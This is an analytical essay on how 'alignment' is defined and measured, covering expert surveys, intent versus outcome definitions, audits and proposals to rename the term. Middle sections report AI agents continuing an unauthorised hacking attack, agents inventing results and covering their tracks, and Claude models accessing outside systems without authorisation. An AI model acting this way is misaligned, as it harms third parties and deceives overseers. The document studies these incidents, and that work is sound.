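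In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17. Of those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative. The experts rated four risks, including bad decisions caused by biased AI, the loss of human skills and human extinction. Researchers from different backgrounds largely agreed on how serious these were, and rated biased decisions and extinction higher than the other two. The one clear difference was that governance researchers thought the risks were closer.

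This is much more agreement than the published insults suggest, but the result may overstate how much the field agrees. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so they probably missed people who no longer want to speak to the other side.

### What counts as evidence

The experts were more divided over how to study the risks. Bo and colleagues asked them to rate how useful it would be to study people, for example by testing a remedy with users, or to use other methods, such as building an automated test. They then estimated how the difference between the two ratings varied with the risk and the expert's background. The table adds up these estimates, starting from a serious present-day risk. A positive number means experts preferred studies of people.

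| Risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions (serious, present) | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Human extinction (serious, future) | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Loss of skills (less serious, present) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| A less serious future risk | 0.03 | −0.29 |

The gap between the columns is always 0.32 because the statistical model estimates a single difference between the two groups. The table does show that technical researchers preferred studies of people for biased decisions, but less strongly than sociotechnical researchers did. Technical researchers also reported working with other disciplines less often than sociotechnical and governance researchers did.

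The interviews suggest some reasons for the split. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers, while a sociotechnical researcher thought careful work with ten people can teach a lot if the questions are good. Trust in numbers does not fully explain the split, because a technical researcher in industry also complained of an obsession with single scores that somebody had made up and everyone else then tried to raise. A governance researcher criticised existing randomised trials of people using AI as badly designed.

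Another technical researcher said that "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output", and admitted assuming that somebody had already done it. The lender's assistant presents the same difficulty. Researchers could test it for politeness and accuracy within hours, and it would score highly. To find the borrowers' loss, they would have to decide that a worse loan counts as a bad output and then compare what borrowers paid with what they could have paid.

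Money and time also affect which studies researchers run. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a study with people that would have cost $300,000. In the survey, experts named lack of time as the biggest obstacle to studying people, followed by lack of funding, and on average every group valued such studies more than it practised them. Some apparent disagreements about evidence may therefore reflect differences in resources. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", which is adding a few human participants to make a study look more valid than it is.

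### Two kinds of incident

Definitions also affect how investigators classify real events. In 2026, AI agents were involved in a hacking incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Großmann reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called it a "misalignment incident". The agents had noted that the attack was outside what people intended, but continued. One reasoned that the task was otherwise impossible and that other agents were doing the same.

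METR applies its label because the behavior departed from what people intended, and would do so even if nobody had been harmed. It used a similar standard in a May 2026 report, which, according to The Decoder, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by inventing results or covering their tracks. An invented result counts under this standard even if the user catches it at once and it does little harm.

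If the agents' written reasoning is a fair guide, they were also misaligned under Christiano's definition. An agent that does something it knows its operator does not want is not trying to do what the operator wants. Someone who judged the agents only by whether they completed their task might have called the attack a success.

The incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems are harder to classify. In the four cases described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. If Claude believed them, it may have been trying to do what its operators wanted but been wrong about where it was. That would be a mistake, not misalignment, under Christiano's definition. The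 false belief makes no difference if alignment is judged by outcomes, because the systems belonged to real organisations.

Anthropic nevertheless blamed alignment as well as security, and named motivated reasoning as one of the problems. This counts as an alignment failure under Christiano's definition if Claude saw signs that its targets were real and explained them away because it wanted to finish. A faulty connection is harder to blame for a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where Anthropic reports that the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

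The choice of definition also affects how many incidents investigators find. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe. The method was sensible for finding harm to outsiders, but the first search could miss a model that reasoned just as badly in a simulation that really was cut off from the internet. Someone who defines misalignment by motive would want to count that case too.

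### Low risk without alignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment is low, even if the models are not fully aligned. It accepts that there is some known misalignment but claims that the expected harm from it is low. It also claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

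METR reviewed this argument in October and judged that the low risk was due more to the models' limited capabilities than to alignment training. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It assessed whether the report's argument held up but did not test the models. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

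A little arithmetic shows how a low risk can hide a badly aligned system. Suppose model A would attempt something catastrophic in 1 of every 10 dangerous situations but would succeed only once in 10,000 attempts. Model B would make an attempt in only 1 of every 10,000 such situations but would succeed once in 10 attempts. The risk in each situation is the same:

model A: 1/10 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000

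model B: 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

Now suppose both become capable enough to succeed half the time. The risk from A rises to 1 in 20, and the risk from B to only 1 in 20,000. A developer who knew only the original risk could not tell which model it had.

A could count as a partial success for now if "aligned" refers to outcomes, but it is misaligned under Christiano's definition. In response to the review, people who care about outcomes could try to keep the models' abilities limited or improve the safeguards as those abilities grow, while people who care about intent would want better evidence of what the models are trying to do. One limitation Anthropic lists for its own argument is that both capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

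### What an auditor could make of "human intent"

The European Union's AI Act refers to AI's "alignment with human intent" and to evaluating models with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Jha and colleagues object that the Act's discussion of audits does not distinguish between ideals of alignment. A test for racial bias and a test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer need quite different methods, and someone who orders an "alignment audit" could get either.

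Suppose an auditor had to apply the phrase "human intent" to the lender's assistant. She sends it 100 test applications from people who qualify for both loans and ask for the cheaper one. It recommends Plus to 90 of them, although Basic would cost each of them less. The assistant has followed human intent in 90% of cases if the phrase means the lender's intent, but in only 10% if it means the applicants'. The word "human" does not help her choose between these readings, because the lender and the applicants are all human.

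The auditor could ask the lender to write down its intentions before the test, as Großmann's argument for fixing the target in advance would suggest. That would stop the lender from changing its stated intentions afterwards, but the lender would still be choosing the standard for its own audit. If it wrote "recommend Plus to everyone who qualifies", it would pass easily. To protect the applicants, the auditor would need a rule about what lenders owe them, which she would have to find outside the phrase, perhaps in consumer law.

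## Proposals to divide, sharpen or drop the term

The phrase "human intent" gives the auditor little help, which is a reason to consider changing the vocabulary. The main proposals differ in what the lender could claim when it advertises its assistant.

| Proposal | What the lender could claim |
|---|---|
| Divide the word | The assistant is "aimable", which leaves open whether its goal is a good one |
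| Qualify the word | The assistant is aligned with the lender's instructions |
| Widen it to institutions | Nothing about alignment until applicants also have a say in how the assistant should treat them |
| Drop it | The results of particular tests, such as how much extra borrowers pay |
| Leave it loose | The assistant is "aligned", and readers have to ask in what sense |

### Aimability and goalcraft

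Some people who worry about AI risk want to replace "alignment" with two words. *Aimability* would mean making a system do what its creator, owner or user intends, whether or not that is good. *Goalcraft* would mean choosing the goals that lead to the best outcomes. The lender's assistant is an example of successful aimability but failed goalcraft. This proposal classifies the work people do on misalignment, whereas LaCroix's three axes classify its causes.

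The word "aimable" was already in use at MIRI. In *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable …”* (2023), Nate Soares writes that most of the problem seems to be pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than deciding where to point it. He thinks the first such minds will probably be a tangle of parts, without a separate "goal slot" into which engineers can put an objective, so building one that keeps a stable goal would itself be an achievement.

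Supporters of the two words argue that almost all technical work on alignment is work on aimability, where a researcher can improve a measurement and publish a paper. If one word covers both tasks, they say, people may think that somebody is working on the choice of goals when hardly anyone is. They overlook philosophers such as Gabriel, who have worked on that choice for years and call that work "alignment" too. But their complaint is reasonable when applied to engineers who announce progress on alignment without mentioning goals.

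Supporters of dividing the term compare the present vocabulary to using one name for both designing car engines and writing navigation software. An engine works equally well whichever way the driver turns, and they think aimability, the ability to direct an AI at a goal, is similarly independent of which goal is chosen.

### The split behind the vocabulary

Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, challenges that independence. The essay draws on unpublished writing by Tushita Jha, who later became first author of the paper on three ideals of alignment. It lists six problems that people call "the alignment problem":

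- preventing a takeover by AI agents;
- making AI systems' reasoning intelligible to people;
- making AI systems good at the tasks people set them;
- making sure that AI strengthens people's control over their lives;
- teaching advanced agents a human utility function;
- making sure that AI has good long-term effects on society.

Grietzer objects that talk of one alignment problem encourages people to pick one item and treat it as the key to the rest. In what Grietzer calls the "Berkeley Model", named after work at the University of California, Berkeley, in the late 2010s, that item is the fifth. On this view, an advanced agent either has a human utility function or wants to take over, so teaching it the right function solves nearly everything.

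People treat their friends well without knowing everything their friends want, which suggests that safe behaviour does not require a complete utility function for what people value. Learning one would not be enough either, since a system can model what people value and still not pursue it.

The Berkeley Model also assumes "content indifference". This is much the same as the "simple thesis", doubted by Gabriel, that engineers can learn how to instil values before anyone chooses which values to instil. Grietzer blames the model for the split between steering a system and choosing its goals, and thinks it still influences how people talk about alignment, although fewer technical researchers now accept it. The word "aligned" does not itself imply the split, since someone can say that a system is aligned with a goal without believing that every goal is equally easy to instil.

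Different goals may need different methods. A rater can see from a conversation whether the lender's assistant recommended Plus. But no rater can see the applicant's income over the next five years, and whether the loan suits the applicant may depend on it. If the lender trains its assistant only on ratings of conversations, getting it to recommend Plus will be much easier than getting it to recommend suitable loans.

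Supporters of the terms "aimability" and "goalcraft" repeat this fault and even present it as an advantage, because they say a researcher can work on one without knowing much about the other. But researchers can use the two names without believing this, just as builders can distinguish the design of a bridge from its materials and still choose them together. The word "aimability" would do little harm if researchers always reported which goals they had tried. For example, "This method works for goals that a rater can check in a minute" would be a useful finding and a warning to the lender.

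### Qualified terms and separate reviewers

Jha and colleagues would keep the word but have researchers specify each time what they are aligning and with what. Researchers who worry about AI takeover mostly study today's models as stand-ins for much more capable ones. Jha and colleagues suggest calling the subject of that work *preference alignment*. A system has preference alignment if it has states resembling preferences and those preferences are desirable by some standard. A critic could then dispute whether a model has preferences, or whether the standard is a good one, without arguing about takeover. People who fear a takeover could discuss whether a failure in today's models is evidence about how future ones will behave.

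The new term could also cause confusion. Someone who knows RLHF will probably take "preference alignment" to mean training on people's choices, because the preferences in RLHF are the raters', whereas this definition refers to the machine's. "Aligned with the lender's instructions" is clumsier but much harder to misunderstand.

*Defining alignment research*, by Richard Ngo, also sharpens the term, but by classifying research instead of systems. Research counts as alignment research if it focuses on the worst ways a system might behave or on the science of how AI systems think. Finding out how a neural network stores facts would count, even if no system behaved better as a result, but making an assistant politer on average would not. Because the definition does not depend on whose values matter, a funder could use it without settling that question, but it would not help the auditor decide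 between the lender and the applicants.

Jha and colleagues also want major conferences to create separate tracks and reviewer pools for different kinds of alignment. Someone who can judge a study of racial bias may not be able to judge one on deceptive alignment. They cite the citation patterns in Roytburg and Miller's network study as evidence that expertise divides in this way, but that study counted joint papers, not citations, and its figures are hard to interpret. The everyday observation that reviewers know some methods better than others is stronger support for the proposal.

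They warn readers not to treat their three ideals as the only possible ones. Separate tracks could still encourage researchers to do so, because anyone who has to choose a track when submitting a paper has a reason to write one that fits.

### Widening alignment to institutions

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) starts from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's 2018 comparison between reward functions and incomplete contracts. Gillian Hadfield co-wrote both papers. People can cooperate under incomplete contracts because norms, markets and laws fill many of the gaps, so the 2025 paper draws on all three for ways to improve language models.

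Norms could prevent a model from recommending a bar to someone who lives where alcohol is illegal. The model would also have to keep up as norms change. A model trained mostly on text from before the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, might treat working from home as unprofessional. The paper draws on law for both outside rules, such as standard documents describing what a model can do, and written principles that developers use in training.

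The economic proposals deal with groups whose interests conflict. A change is a *Pareto improvement* if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Suppose a model scores 90 for usefulness among a majority group and 60 among a minority, while a new version would score 88 and 75. A developer who accepted only Pareto improvements would reject the new version, because the majority would lose 2 points. Stanczak and colleagues suggest building a social welfare function into the reward instead. The new version would score higher under an egalitarian function that counts only the lowest score (75 against 60) and under a Nash function, which multiplies the scores (6,600 against 5,400).

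The idea of a contract fits a chatbot less well. In the paper's account, a user proposes a contract by writing a prompt, and the model rejects it by failing to converge on the desired output. But the model usually gets its rewards in training, before the user types anything. Failing to learn something is also different from refusing to do it. Stanczak and colleagues warn against taking the contract too literally, since designers may then think their job is just to finish writing it. They see the gaps in the contract as a democratic opportunity, and want interfaces and institutions through which the people affected can help decide what models should do. They deliberately leave out the technical details, so it is hard to judge how well this would work.

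The widening is also more limited than STS scholars want. Institutions supply the standards and methods, but the language model is still the main thing being aligned. If a housing office closed its phone line, its chatbot's users would be worse off, even though nothing that most of these methods adjust would have changed.

Grietzer considered adding an "institutional alignment problem" to the technical one but decided against it, because the name suggests that a good institution gets people to carry out a utility function somebody has already chosen. This objection is fair against an institution that merely enforces the developer's goals, but weaker against Stanczak and colleagues, who want people to keep deliberating about the goals.

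### Großmann's three claims

Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, is not solvable, and would not be enough to prevent harm even if it were solved. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, so each needs its own evidence.

Großmann's first claim is that "human values" do not supply a single, unchanging target. Defining alignment by its consequences does not help, because the consequences may depend on facts that nobody knows. In one example, an AI system helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds to its target, which seems harmless. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction, and the same help could then be dangerous. The argument is a good reason to distrust the phrase "aligned with human values", but it does not affect a narrow target such as a list of approved actions, which Großmann accepts that developers can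 specify.

The second claim draws on proofs about how hard it is to check computer programs. Suppose a simple lending program bases its decision on ten yes-or-no answers. An auditor could test all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible applications. With 100 answers there would be about 1.3 × 10³⁰, too many to test one by one. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method, however clever, is fast in every case. The problem is undecidable for sufficiently general programs, so no procedure can always give the right answer.

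These results describe the hardest cases. The auditor has to check one particular program, which may be much easier, and she could insist on a simpler one. The lender could also add a small piece of ordinary software that always displays the cost of both loans, whatever the assistant writes. She would then need to check only that software to verify that applicants see both prices, though she still couldn't guarantee that the assistant would never talk someone out of the cheaper loan. Großmann concedes that the proofs do not make every restricted system hard to check, and uses them to rule out a *general* guarantee for systems in open-ended settings, so "not solvable" overstates the conclusion.

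He adds that rare failures matter when a system is heavily used. If an assistant fails in one conversation in a million and has ten million conversations a day, it will fail about ten times a day. Customer service can correct ten misquoted prices, but ten attacks on a power grid would be a disaster. Whether a low failure rate is good enough therefore depends on what happens when the system fails.

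Großmann is arguing partly against MIRI's call to stop AI development until somebody has solved the alignment problem, which suggests a solution that works once and for all. Carlsmith sets a less demanding standard in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* He requires avoiding a loss of control and getting the main benefits of superintelligent AI, but does not require the result to be permanent or the systems to be completely aligned. The proofs about checking programs do not show that a solution of this kind is impossible.

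The third claim is that aligned systems can still do harm through their effects on one another and on society. Suppose a small group of hackers would normally give up on attacking unfamiliar software, but an assistant explains how the software is organised, interprets some logs and adapts a piece of code. Each answer may be acceptable on its own, but together they make the attack possible. Großmann also reports a study of groups of AI agents built on models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The groups achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. As he acknowledges, no study of this kind shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so this one is better evidence that current training is insufficient than that alignment itself is insufficient.

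Alignment can be necessary even if it is insufficient, and Großmann agrees that it remains an important way to control risk. He mainly wants society to monitor the effects of AI continuously, hold the people who deploy it responsible and prepare institutions for harm now, without waiting for a solution that may never come.

His third claim also depends on treating alignment as a property of individual systems. If "aligned" meant that running the systems led to good outcomes, a group of systems that caused serious harm would not be aligned, and alignment would be sufficient by definition.

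### The case for a loose term

Bensinger defends this outcome-based meaning. He has mostly given up on getting everyone to use "alignment" the same way, and asks only that people specify intent alignment or outcome alignment when the difference matters. He cares more about keeping researchers' attention on good outcomes than about having a crisp technical concept, which would at best be a rough substitute for what people want. The history of RLHF gives his view some support, because engineers who relied on the crisp standard of rater preference ended up rewarding web addresses that did not work.

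Critics find the broad meaning strange. One objected that an AI could want to murder everyone and still count as aligned, as long as its makers had ensured that it would fail. Bensinger replied that many political alliances are like that, and that people call two countries "aligned" without assuming that either cares about the other as much as itself. This is a good defence of the word choice, but a developer told that a system is aligned in this sense still has to ask what will happen when it becomes more capable.

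His own usage depends on more than outcomes. He counts making an AI too socially inept to deceive its operators as alignment research, but not necessarily designing an air gap, which cuts its computer off from outside networks, even though either might prevent the same disaster. He leaves out the air gap because it changes the AI's surroundings and not the AI, although he has also described MIRI's idea of the alignment problem as including such isolation. Even the loose term excludes some work, but it is hard to tell which because nobody has stated the boundary clearly.

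A reader of Grietzer's essay defended broad labels by comparing "alignment" to "ethics". The reader argued that "I study ethics" is more informative than "I study philosophy", even though ethicists may study topics as different as the nature of morality and the fair distribution of donated organs. Another reader answered that broad labels cause trouble when people wrongly think they mean the same thing by them, and pointed to a machine learning workshop that used "alignment" mostly for doing tasks well. The two words also differ because a company that calls its product "aligned" is recommending it, while people who say they study ethics are not claiming to be good.

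A replacement term would also have to catch on. One reader suggested "AInotkilleveryoneism" for work on preventing a takeover. The name would clearly distinguish that work from tasks such as reducing spelling mistakes, but another reader feared it would make journalists take the danger less seriously.

### Choosing a concept by its effects

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, offer a method for choosing between definitions, which they apply to a neighbouring term. The method, *conceptual engineering*, starts by asking what people need a concept for. They want a concept of AI safety to explain what the field's typical research projects have in common, and to help reduce harm from AI. They compare three candidates, under which AI safety would consist of:

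- all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems;
- research on catastrophic harm from future systems;
- research that uses the methods of safety engineering.

They choose the first definition. The second would exclude much ordinary safety research, such as making today's models resistant to attack, and the third would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power. The broad definition also reveals connections that the others hide. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of what was in its training text, so the two problems may share a remedy. The definition still leaves out some research, such as work on who may legitimately hold power over others, which need not be about reducing harm.

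Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about reducing harm is weaker. They imagine three research communities, one for each definition. The first does best because it ranks projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent. But a definition only determines which projects belong to the field, and does not make anyone good at ranking them. Real funders with a broad remit might prefer projects with quick, measurable results. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer a similar worry by saying that research on catastrophes would still get priority if it deserved it. But funders would then have to judge how likely a catastrophe is, and the two sides disagree about that.

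The method could still be useful for "alignment". Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the *manifest* concept, which people think they are using, from the *operative* one, which determines how they actually apply a word. When researchers describe their goal as alignment with human values but measure which of two answers raters prefer, their manifest and operative concepts differ. Someone could identify a conference's operative concept by studying the papers it accepts rather than its call for papers, and then ask who gains or loses from that concept.

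Harding and Kirk-Giannini lean the opposite way from Jha and colleagues on practical arrangements. They want researchers to present work on social and catastrophic harms at the same venues, and they want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. A conference could partly satisfy both proposals by publishing the work together but choosing reviewers by expertise. This would be difficult for a paper that belongs to both sides, such as a test of whether reducing false statements makes a model better at deception. Reviewers from separate pools would understand only half of the paper, and reviewers from a single pool might understand neither half. The organisers could assign such papers one reviewer from each side and check whether these pairs caught mistakes that reviewers from one side missed.
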